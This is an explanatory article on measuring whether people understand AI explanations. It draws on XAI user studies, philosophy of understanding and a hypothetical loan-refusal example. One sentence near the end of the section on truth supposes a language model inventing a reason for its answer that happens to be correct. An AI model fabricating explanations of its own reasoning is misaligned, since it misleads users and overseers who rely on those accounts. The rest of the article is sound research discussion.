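# Measuring whether a person understood an AI explanation

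## What does a test of understanding test?

An AI explanation is anything a person sees, reads or hears that is meant to make an AI system's output understandable. The output may be a decision about that person, such as a refused loan, or a lesson, such as a mathematical proof or the idea behind a chess move. Explainable AI is the field that builds and evaluates explanations of how AI systems behave. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace the field's roots to the expert systems of the 1970s. The field grew quickly in the 2010s. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years.

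Law has added to the demand for tests of understanding. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, point to the European Union's data protection regulation, which proposed a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions. They add that it remains unclear what makes an explanation meaningful. At the least, the person who receives it should understand it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes understandability, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which happens in the person. A designer can revise an explanation alone, but has to test it with the person to find out whether the revision improved their understanding.

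### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model that approves applicants only if their monthly income minus debt payments is at least 1,000 euros and they have missed no payment in the last year. Applicant A earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 1,600 on debts and has missed no payment. The model refuses A, and the lender explains in a letter that A has 800 euros left each month and that it requires 1,000.

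Everything in the letter is true, but it omits the half of the rule about missed payments, and A cannot discover the gap from the letter alone. Omission is not a fault in itself. Sokol and Flach mention the underground map, which passengers can use to reach their station even though its distances are inaccurate. A wanted to know why this application failed, and missed payments played no part in that. The omission becomes a problem when A uses the letter for another purpose.

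### The explanation, the system and the subject

A test has to target one of three things a person can understand: the explanation, the AI system it describes, or the subject matter (here, household credit). Suppose A's sister has 1,500 euros left each month but missed a payment in March. A tells her that she will get the loan, but the model rejects her application. A read the letter correctly and still has a wrong picture of the model. A programmer at the lender who knows both conditions could have predicted the rejection, but may not know whether people with 800 euros left default more often than people with 1,000. A debt counsellor might know that without having heard of the model.

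The gap between explanation and system shows up in experiments. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), the study closest to the lender's case, trained a neural network on credit data and presented it as a system that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. One group of 54 people, given no further help, saw charts of how much each factor had contributed to an applicant's score. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the chart, such as which two factors had mattered most. The other six could not, such as whether the score would go up if one factor increased, and the right answer to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People got 67.6% of the answerable questions right and 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. A second group saw curves of how the score would change as a single factor changed, and they recognised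 only 16.4% of the questions that their curves could not answer.

Some of this may be reluctance to tick "cannot tell", which can feel like giving up. But the interviews that preceded the survey suggest that some people also misread the chart. Nine people without training in machine learning explained their answers aloud, and four of them mistakenly took a factor's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change it. A contribution describes the factor's present value, and the chart doesn't show what a different value would do. The scoring also needs care, because someone who guesses from common sense that paying on time more often would raise the score is probably right about the model but is still marked wrong. The test measures whether people know what the explanation can't tell them, rather than how much they know about the system.

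The pattern appears even when the explanations are exactly accurate. Xuan and colleagues ensured this accuracy in a 2023 study by using simple models. They asked 200 British participants to judge statements about a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For a plot of how the prediction changes with two of the inputs, 85% were right about what the plot showed. On statements that the explanation neither confirmed nor ruled out, the best result among four explanation types was 39%, compared with 33% for blind guessing.

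*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes supplying what an explanation leaves out by pairing it with another, chosen to increase comprehension and reduce misreading. But when the nine interviewees had three explanations side by side that together held every answer, they often stayed with their favourite and read the others as confirming it. In the later survey, a chatbot helped by telling people why their explanation could not answer their question. People who received only this help recognised 49.7% of the questions that the contribution chart left open, and those who also received a suitable second explanation recognised 65.7%. Both chatbot groups spent about 50% longer on the study than the group without help, so extra time may account for part of their gain over that group.

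People also seem to notice these differences in their own understanding. In a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants rated separately how well they understood the loan attributes, the information about the AI and the explanations. The kind of assistance they received significantly affected their ratings for the AI information and the explanations, but not for the loan attributes. These three ratings correspond only roughly to subject, system and explanation, and participants were judging their own understanding.

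When an AI is the teacher, the learner needs to understand the subject but doesn't need to know how the system works inside. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) counts teaching a grammar rule to a language learner or a board game to a new player as explanation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) starts from OpenAI's release, on 6 October 2026, of a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof material. A mathematician who works through one of those proofs may come to understand the theorem without learning anything about how the system found it. The paper cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of its computation. Other philosophers dispute how widely that argument applies.

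Learning a subject from an AI also requires evidence that the results describe the phenomenon, as Zhu and colleagues explain. The lender's letter is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what produced the refusal. But if the 1,000-euro line has nothing to do with who repays, anyone who takes the letter as a lesson in household budgeting has learned something false from it.

The three objects are connected. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) distinguishes understanding why a model made one decision from understanding the model as a whole, but argues that the first requires some of the second. This is because a person who understands a decision should be able to answer "what if" questions about it, and those answers depend on how the model works. A can work out that 200 euros more a month would remove the shortfall, but not whether it would also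 bring approval, because that depends on the half of the rule that A has never seen.

### Forms of explanation

The lender could have explained the refusal in other ways.

- A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, so A might get a bar chart in which debt payments pull hardest towards refusal.
- A counterfactual gives a change that would have led to a different output: with debt payments of 1,400 euros instead of 1,600, the model would have approved A.
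- An example-based explanation sets a comparable case beside A's, perhaps an earlier applicant who also had 800 euros left and also got a refusal.
- A concept-based explanation replaces raw inputs with an idea people already use, such as "stretched budget".
- A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, as the letter does. When a language model writes one about its own answer, the result is a self-explanation.

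The forms of explanation overlap. Sokol and Flach note that a counterfactual can be an artificial case or a real one taken from the data, and a real one is also an example. It matters more to a tester that each form leaves out different information. The bar chart doesn't show A how much debts must fall. The counterfactual does, but it doesn't show which factor weighed most in the refusal. Seven of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed inferred that anyway, taking the factors in the smallest set of changes to be the most important. A question that is fair for one form may therefore have no answer in another, so the tester has to write the questions for the particular explanation.

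### Recall, satisfaction and comprehension

A recall question asks for something the explanation stated. For the lender's letter, one such question is how much money A has left each month. The letter gives the answer, 800 euros, so a person can get it right by copying the number. Often the question does not even test memory, because the explanation is still on the screen. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects items from real questionnaires, including one that asks which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis according to the results. If the results are shown as a ranked chart, the person only needs to read off the top three bars.

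Satisfaction is a person's opinion of the explanation, such as whether it was clear, detailed enough or helpful. Self-reported understanding is the person's own rating of how well they understood. Neither tests understanding, because there is no answer to mark as right or wrong. The healthcare review has many self-report items, such as "I understand what the system is thinking". Another asks patients or clinicians whether they agree that they understand how the model would behave for another patient. To test this, the researcher could have described another patient and asked what the model would do.

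A comprehension question makes the person use the content. For example, a question about the letter could be whether the shortfall would be gone if A's debt payments fell by 150 euros a month and nothing else changed. The answer is no, because A would have 950 euros left. The letter does not give that number, so the person has to see that lower debt payments raise the amount left over, and that this amount has to reach 1,000. A single yes-or-no question is weak evidence, since half of those who guess will pass. Sokol and Flach make the general point with the example of a student who memorises the answers to a set of questions, passes the exam and then cannot solve a related problem.

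Studies ask direct questions of this kind less often than one might expect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that user studies typically measure how well people perform a task with explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much understanding and trust they report. Comprehension may affect all of these measures, but none tests it directly.

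### Experts, lay people or nobody

Tests also differ in who takes them and what task they involve. The standard division, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, sorts evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers review real applications with the explanations, and researchers count the wrongful refusals they catch |
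| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Members of the public read A's letter and answer questions about invented applicants |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for explanation quality | Researchers count the conditions in the rule |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but they cost the most because doctors and loan officers are busy and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these tests to include a demanding baseline, which is how well people do the same task with explanations written by other people. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and draw on a far larger pool of participants. Their simplified task is usually called a proxy task, although Doshi-Velez and Kim used that phrase for the tests without people.

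It is hard to tell from a test's level which kind of understanding it is meant to measure. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded examples is a system that gives homework hints, which researchers judge by whether students later do better on a test. That test measures understanding of the subject matter. One of their human-grounded examples asks people to predict the model's output (simulatability), which measures understanding of the system. Another human-grounded example asks people to pick the better of two explanations, which measures satisfaction, even though it may use the same participants.

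Functionally-grounded tests can at best measure understandability, and only if the formal measure tracks what people find easy to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model. They mentioned decision trees, which reach an output through a branching series of questions, as a type that many consider interpretable. Later results cast doubt on even that example. Sokol and Flach cite an experiment in which a drawing of a decision tree misled people without technical expertise into thinking the top question was about the most important factor. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) holds that people's understanding of a model depends on how simple it is to think about, and that a simpler architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues,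 people saw the full structure of either a decision tree or a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs, and were right about what it showed only half the time.

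## What is understanding, and can its definition be turned into a test?

Before marking an answer as a sign of understanding, a tester needs some idea of what understanding is. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through science and everyday events. In one example, a woman's knee knocks a café table and spills her coffee. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, considers someone who learns from reliable testimony that the knock caused the spill. This person knows the cause but may still have no idea whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have stayed in the cup if nobody had touched the table. Grimm thinks that someone who understands why the coffee spilled can answer such questions, and that this takes more mental work than believing what one is told.

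### Grasping how things depend on one another

Philosophers often say that a person who understands something "grasps" it, and Grimm tries to make the metaphor definite. Grimm compares mental grasping to the way a hand grasps a set of levers, by moving one and finding out what happens to the others, rather than the way it holds a ball. A person grasps how the parts of a system depend on one another if they can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will change another. This account applies to a single event, such as the spill, and to something as large as the New York subway.

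Jonathan Kvanvig puts more weight on how a person relates pieces of information about a subject. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between them. A tester who follows Kvanvig would ask A how the debt payments in the lender's letter relate to the 800 euros, and how the 800 euros relate to the refusal. A tester who follows Grimm would change one of the items and ask what else changes. With a letter this short, both testers would probably pass the same people. With a long explanation they might not, since a person can explain how everything connects and still be unable to work out what follows when a number changes.

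Some philosophers doubt that such abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, because a person who knows this would also have got the colour right if the light had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". This dispute has limited importance for a tester, because virtually all philosophers accept that someone can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it, and they widely agree that such a person lacks the ability to reason with it.

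Asking people whether they understand an explanation doesn't establish whether they do. Philosopher of science Henk de Regt separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argues that a person can have either without the other. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is not transparent, so people can be wrong about whether they have it.

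### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills's paper "Understanding Why" (2016) lists six abilities that could almost serve as a test plan. Hills argues that understanding why a fact p is true takes more than believing that q is the reason for it. In one of her examples, someone accepts on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim idea of how that duty bears on the giving. Hills thinks this person lacks control over the link between p and q, and she describes that control as the six abilities of a person who understands.

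Most of the six correspond to a test that researchers already use. In an explain-back, a person restates the explanation in their own words. In forward simulation, they predict the system's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if an input they have already seen were altered. A transfer problem is one that the explanation did not cover but that a person who grasped the explanation can solve. In the table, p is that the model refused A, and q is that A has 800 euros left each month when the model requires 1,000. The symbols p′ and q′ stand for a similar case and its reason.

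| What the person can do | In the lender's case | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | A reads the letter and works out that paying 150 euros less on debts would not be enough | Comprehension questions |
| Explain why p in their own words | A tells a friend why the model refused, without reciting the letter | Explain-back |
| Conclude p from q | Given only the 800 euros, A concludes that the model will refuse | Predicting the output for the case already explained |
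| Conclude p′ from q′ | A concludes that the model will also refuse someone with 950 euros left | Forward or counterfactual simulation, or a transfer problem if the new case is less similar |
| Give the reason q, knowing p | A picks the shortfall from a list of possible reasons for the refusal | Naming the cause |
| Give the reason q′, knowing p′ | The model refuses someone who earns 3,000 euros and pays 2,300 on debts, and A names a shortfall of 300 | Diagnosing a new case |

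A can do two of these from memory. Having just read that 800 euros led to a refusal, A can recall either the amount or the outcome when given the other, without thinking about the rule. The rows with a new case are harder to get right without understanding, and diagnosing a new case can reveal what A has missed about the model. If a tester asks why the model refused A's sister, who had enough money left but had missed a payment, A has no reason to give or makes one up.

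Hills's list doesn't require the person to notice that an explanation is bad. Khalifa's account covers this, because he ties understanding to evaluating explanations. On his account, a person considers rival explanations, compares them against the evidence and comes to believe the one that does best. A tester could give A two letters, one giving the shortfall as the reason and the other giving A's age, along with a few past decisions to check them against. Or the tester could plant an error in the explanation and see whether A finds it.

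De Regt's own account, proposed with Dennis Dieks, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Someone who understands the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can tell without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will strike the walls harder. The matching question for A would be whether taking out a second loan would help or hurt the application. A person who can answer only by putting numbers into a formula might do well at forward simulation but still not meet de Regt's standard.

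*Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) defines understanding something as having mental representations of it that one can manipulate. Which representations count depends on their practical effects, but the manipulation itself only has to be mental, so a person could understand without saying or doing anything. A tester can't observe the manipulation and has to infer it from what the person does, which makes every test in the table indirect evidence.

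### A definition for explainable AI

Speith and co-authors (2024) responded to this difficulty by proposing that explainable AI should define understanding through abilities from the start. They set four criteria for a useful concept. It must draw on research in the disciplines that work on explainable AI, so that computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists can all accept it. It must suit people with different needs. Experimenters must be able to measure it, which is hard with an account like Wilkenfeld's. And it must make clear how understanding serves aims such as fairness or accountability, because people rarely want to understand a hiring system for its own sake.

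Philosophers, educational psychologists and human factors researchers all describe understanding partly in terms of abilities, and Speith and co-authors sorted these abilities into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants.

- Recognising is seeing what a piece of information refers to, as when the hiring manager reads that April is in tenth place. Lay people may fail even at this if they get a heatmap without labels.
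- Assessing is judging when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate. Experimenters have tested it by asking people to choose between models or to check parts of one, and planted errors belong here too.
- Predicting is estimating what the system will output for a given input. A careers consultant with enough experience of the system might manage this without knowing how it works.
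- Intervening is changing something in order to reach a goal. April might tailor her next application, while a developer might alter the system itself.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output, or describing the system's parts and how they interact. A partial explanation might name one influential factor, and a complete one would cover everything.
- Designing is specifying the parts of a system, and how they fit together, so that it meets set requirements. Training a neural network doesn't count, because a developer can do that without being able to specify how the result works. Speith and co-authors knew of no experiment that had tested this ability.

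To intervene, a person starts from the result they want and looks for conditions that would produce it, whereas predicting means working out the result from given conditions. The letter gives A only half of what they need to intervene, because it leaves out the condition about missed payments.

Speith and co-authors arrange the clusters as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. Abilities higher up tend to be more demanding, but the order has exceptions. Someone may be able to explain exactly how the system arrived at April's rank but know too little about the job to judge whether the rank was reasonable. A tester therefore can't assume that someone who shows an ability high in the pyramid also has all the abilities below it.

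Not every explanation should aim for the highest level of understanding. If April wants to know whether her rejection was unfair, she needs to assess that one decision and what role her sex or ethnicity played in it. An auditor who certifies the system has to assess its results as a whole and predict whether they will stay fair. If the results are unfair, a developer has to intervene. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone designing a test, because it ties the choice of test to what the person needs to do afterwards. A wants a loan next year, so asking A what to change is more relevant than asking A to restate the letter.

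Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding more coarsely, into comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how"), each of which can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the lyrics of the "99 bottles" song by repeating the same lines while a counter runs down to zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines repeat as long as the counter is above zero. A learner with deep comprehension also sees how the falling counter eventually ends the repetition, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the "1 bottles" mistake by rearranging the program requires deep enabledness.

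"Comprehension" is narrower here than in "comprehension question", since a comprehension question makes people use what they have read. Roughly, explaining belongs with comprehension, while intervening and designing belong with enabledness. Assessing and predicting don't fit neatly into either. The six clusters give a tester more guidance on what to ask, but the division into comprehension and enabledness makes it easier to see a mismatch between explaining and intervening, which the pyramid puts side by side. For example, native English speakers use "she is reading" and "she reads" correctly without effort, but many could not state the rule and would fail a test that asked only for it.

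The division into shallow and deep also raises the question of where to set the pass mark. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it going around. That counts as understanding in a classroom but may not in a university seminar on astrophysics, although the child's mind is the same in both places. Wei builds a logic with numbered levels, in which anyone who meets a higher standard for a fact also meets the lower ones. Ideal understanding would mean meeting every standard.

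Wei's earlier logic, on which this one builds, represents understanding why φ is the case as ∃t₁∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)). This means that there is an explanation t₁ of φ and a further explanation t₂ of why t₁ explains φ, and person i knows this. For the refusal, t₁ could be that A has 800 euros left, and t₂ that the model requires 1,000. A tester can turn the formula into two questions, first asking why the model refused and then why that led to a refusal. Someone who can answer only the first question knows why the model refused but doesn't understand why. The logic doesn't specify what makes one standard more demanding than another, so the tester still has to choose a pass mark that suits the purpose.

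### Two objections to defining understanding by ability

A person might have the ability without the understanding. Suppose the lender published a table with the model's decision for every combination of income, debt payments and missed payments. A's brother could correctly predict the decision for any applicant by looking it up, without knowing the rule. Someone could also pass an explain-back by reciting the letter.

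Speith and co-authors reply that reciting is not really explaining and a lucky guess is not really predicting, so the test is at fault. Testers can ask for a reformulation, or for predictions across a range of changed cases. This deals well with recitation and luck, but not with the brother, whose table covers the changed cases too. To deal with him, the tester can take the table away. If incomes and debt payments run from 1 to 5,000 whole euros, and an applicant either has or hasn't missed a payment, the table has 50 million entries. Nobody can memorise that, so a person who answers reliably without it must be using something much shorter, most likely the rule. Wei mentions a related idea from recent philosophy, that understanding involves compressing a long list of facts into a compact representation from which a person can recover them. Taking the table away doesn't work for very small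 systems. A model with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, which anyone can learn by heart, so the tester has to ask for something other than predictions.

Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* offers another way to exclude the brother, by requiring skill where others require ability. Good eyesight is an ability, but people with sharper eyes don't understand more than others. Spotting tumours in X-rays is a skill, because people have to learn it through deliberate practice and have some control over how they use it. Stuart adds that a skill is more developed if it holds up better when circumstances change. A tester can check that by varying the wording and layout as well as the cases. The brother would fail on any case missing from the table.

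Conversely, a person might understand an explanation but be unable to perform well on a test of it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that practical abilities are more plausibly a consequence of a system's interpretability than what constitutes it, and the same could be true of understanding. Explaining requires language, and even changing an input requires some physical ability. A might understand the refusal perfectly but write a poor answer because the test is in A's third language.

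Speith and co-authors concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but defend them as a working definition and add that people often need the performance itself. If the hiring manager understands April's rejection but can't put the reasons into words, April is no better off. This is a fair reason to demand an explanation from the manager, but a weaker reason to demand one from April, who may only need to know what to do next. Hills's account is less demanding, since it requires only that people can do these things in the right sort of circumstances. The tester has to supply those circumstances, for example by letting people speak, draw or choose between answers.

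How much to rely on an explain-back depends partly on whether understanding has to be articulate. Linda Zagzebski connects understanding with being able to state one's reasons. Some people can plausibly tell a male chick from a female one without being able to say how, but it is much less plausible that someone could understand the American Civil War without being able to describe how any of it fits together. In later work, Grimm holds that understanding can also be inarticulate. If he is right, an explain-back will fail some people who understand, and a prediction test could identify them.

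### Does understanding require truth?

Grimm puts a second observer in the café, a shaman who believes he can move objects by willing it. He has some reason to believe this, because people have humoured him for years. He willed the cup to tip over just before it did, so he concludes that he caused the spill. He can say what would have happened if he had not willed it, and his story fits everything else he believes. Grimm credits him with subjective understanding, which means he grasps a representation that fits his picture of the world. Objective understanding also requires the representation to be more or less correct.

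Philosophers call a mental state factive if it can only be about something true. Knowledge is factive, and Hills, Duncan Pritchard and others hold that understanding why something is the case is factive too. Catherine Elgin argues that understanding in general is not. Physicists use the ideal gas model to understand real gases, although it falsely treats their molecules as points that don't attract one another. Copernicus wrongly thought that the planets moved in circles, but he still understood the solar system better than astronomers who put the Earth at the centre.

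Those who think understanding requires truth can answer that physicists don't believe the false part. Grimm describes their attitude as qualified assent, meaning they accept how a gas would behave if its molecules were points. This answer works better for gases than for Copernicus, who believed in his circles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats understanding why something is so separately from understanding a whole subject. For a whole subject, it includes moderate positions between the two camps, such as the view that a person's central beliefs about the subject must be true but some peripheral ones may be false. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, drops the truth requirement altogether and instead requires that people can manipulate their representation of the world to serve the interests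 at stake in the context.

How this dispute is resolved determines whether someone who has mastered a false explanation should pass. Suppose the lender's letter is false, and the model ignores debts and refused A because of A's postcode. A can restate the letter and work out what it implies for other applicants. A has understood the letter, as the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley understood the theory of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. But A doesn't understand the model. For Hills, q has to be the real reason for p, and here it isn't. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, would reach the same verdict, because he takes the primary object of understanding to be causal relationships in the world, not statements about them. Elgin has no reason to disagree, because she tolerates only falsehoods that help people deal with the facts, and this one would lead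 A to pay off debts and be refused again.

The two sides disagree about useful simplifications. A lender might use a large neural network to make its decisions and explain the network to a customer with a two-line rule that agrees with it in 97 of every 100 cases. Elgin and Søndergaard could say that a customer who learns the rule understands the network fairly well. A strict defender of truth would say that the customer understands the rule, and understands the network only so far as the rule correctly describes it. The tester has to choose between these views when writing the answer key, because the right answers can come from either the rule or the network. If the tester draws ten cases at random, there is about a 74% chance (0.97 to the power of ten) that the rule and the network agree on all of them, so most such tests would give the customer the same score under both keys. If the tester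 deliberately picks cases where they disagree, a customer who applies the rule gets every answer right under the rule's key and every answer wrong under the network's.

Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, suggests avoiding the choice by treating accuracy and intelligibility as separate standards for judging understanding, and defines intelligibility to include abilities. A tester following this approach would give one mark for what the person can do with the explanation and another for how accurate their resulting picture of the system or subject is. A with the false letter would score high on the first and low on the second. Combining the marks into a single total would hide this difference, as well as whether the person or the explanation was at fault.

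Even a correct picture may not be enough if the person got it by luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader who learns why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from a book whose contents are true only by accident. In Grimm's version, the author wrote the book as a joke, did no research and happened to get everything right. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands, because the reader has grasped how the facts connect. Pritchard thinks invented facts can't provide understanding even if they turn out to be accurate. A language model could put someone in the same position by making up a reason for its answer that happens to be the real one. That person would give the same answers as someone with a properly researched explanation, so a tester who marks only the answers in effect sides with Kvanvig. A tester who agrees with Pritchard also has to check where the explanation came from.

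## Why are ratings and better decisions not enough?

To test any of these abilities, someone has to write questions, settle the right answers and mark the replies. Researchers can save time by asking people how well they understood an explanation, or by having them make decisions with the AI's help and counting how many they get right. But either measure can be high for someone who didn't understand the explanation and low for someone who did.

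### What researchers measure

Much research on explainable AI involves no participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had evaluated their method with people. Some of the others claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment.

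The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not look for "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, so it could easily miss a paper that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five papers evaluated explanations with users. The two figures differ widely, but both indicate that most methods are not tested with users.

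A study with human participants may still not test whether they understood the explanation. Many of the 128 papers did little more than ask participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one had obvious flaws such as grammatical errors. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted them by what they measured. These are the totals for five of the measures, counted from the entries in their overview. A paper can appear in more than one row.

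| What the study measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 31 |
| Understanding of the model, by a test | 25 |
| Understanding of the model, by self-rating | 22 |
| Performance on a task with the AI's help | 20 |
| Satisfaction | 10 |

Nine papers both tested understanding and asked for a self-rating. Counting those nine once, 38 of the 97 papers measured understanding of the model by a test, a self-rating or both. Of the 20 papers that measured how well people performed with the AI's help, only five also tested understanding. In the other 15, readers can't check whether people who performed better had understood more.

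Whether explanations appear to improve understanding depends partly on how it is measured. Rong and colleagues list eight studies in which explanations raised self-rated understanding compared with no explanation, and three in which they did not clearly raise it. For tested understanding, they list eight studies with a positive result and seven with an insignificant, negative or mixed one. Four of these studies are counted in both groups because the result depended on the type of explanation, data or test. The studies differ too much for these counts to show the size of the gap between rated and tested understanding, but a researcher who relied on ratings alone would judge explanations more favorably.

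### Why people overrate their understanding

The best-known questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and co-authors published in 2018. People rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals. One statement is that they know from the explanation how the system works. Studies are easier to compare when they use the same questions, but most of the satisfaction studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed used their own, and only two used the scale.

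A could sincerely agree with all of those statements about the lender's letter. The letter is clear, it answers A's question, and it seems complete because nothing in it hints at the missing condition. A would rate the explanation as satisfying, despite being about to give a sister the wrong advice.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised a procedure that exposes this kind of overconfidence, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked students at Yale to rate how well they understood various devices. The students then wrote a detailed explanation of how a device worked and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were consistently lower, as if trying to explain the device had revealed gaps that the students hadn't known about. The students then answered a diagnostic question about the device and read an expert's account of how it works.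 The first experiment had only 16 participants, but Rozenblit and Keil also found the effect for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, and other researchers have since found it for voting and mental disorders.

The illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for knowledge of facts (such as the names of capitals), procedures (such as baking) or film plots. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed, all of which could affect someone reading an AI explanation.

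- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. With a chart on the screen, it is easy to mistake the ability to look something up for knowledge of it.
- People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A can name income, debts and a threshold.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation of something complex is finished. Someone who is asked for the capital of Peru knows what a full answer looks like, but A has no such standard for a credit model.
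- People get much more practice at recalling facts than at explaining how complicated things work, so they have had few chances to discover that they can't.

Suh and colleagues cite evidence that even specialists can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

### Rating, explaining and rating again with an AI

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure for feature attributions. Participants acted as private lenders on an invented crowd-lending platform, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

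Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each cell shaded to show how much that fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. The shading came from SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on a game-theory method for dividing credit among players. SHAP starts from the average risk, which was 32% here, and assigns each fact a number of percentage points so that the average and these points add up to the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points. Participants could also load more requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model predicted.

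One group was 40 people recruited through a university mailing list, who took part by video call with a moderator. The other was 107 crowd workers, who were required to have a degree and worked alone. Everyone rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage they did. Only the crowd workers did the first stage, which gave them five minutes with the predictions and no explanations.

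| Rating given after | Moderated (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing which answers were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before seeing any explanation. The explanations raised their average rating by about 0.4 points, a statistically significant increase that a researcher who stopped there would have reported as a success. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had right after exploring the explanations.

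Just writing an explanation led 48% of the moderated participants to lower their rating, compared with 25% of the crowd workers, whose average hardly moved. The crowd workers had spent less time exploring the spreadsheet (3.8 minutes versus 9.8) and writing (6.7 minutes versus 10.9), which suggests that explaining something reduces overconfidence only in people who make a serious attempt. The difference could also be because a moderator's presence makes people more modest, or because the two groups came from different populations.

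Answering the prediction questions did not lower the average rating in either group, so people apparently can't tell from taking a test how badly they are doing. The crowd workers' ratings fell only when they saw their results, at which point 67% of them lowered their rating.

Those results were poor. Six questions asked people to choose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get about 1.9 of the eight questions right on average (6/5 + 2/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Their wrong answers were still closer than guesses. Across all answers, right and wrong, they missed by about one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

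The scores alone don't show that everyone had been overconfident. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which factors mattered more than others, and that a 7 meant also understanding the weight of particular values and how they interact. Placing a borrower in the right 20-point range requires understanding closer to a 7, so someone who honestly chose a 4 could fail most of the questions without having overstated their understanding. The drop in people's own ratings is better evidence of an illusion, because it shows that many later thought their first rating had been too high.

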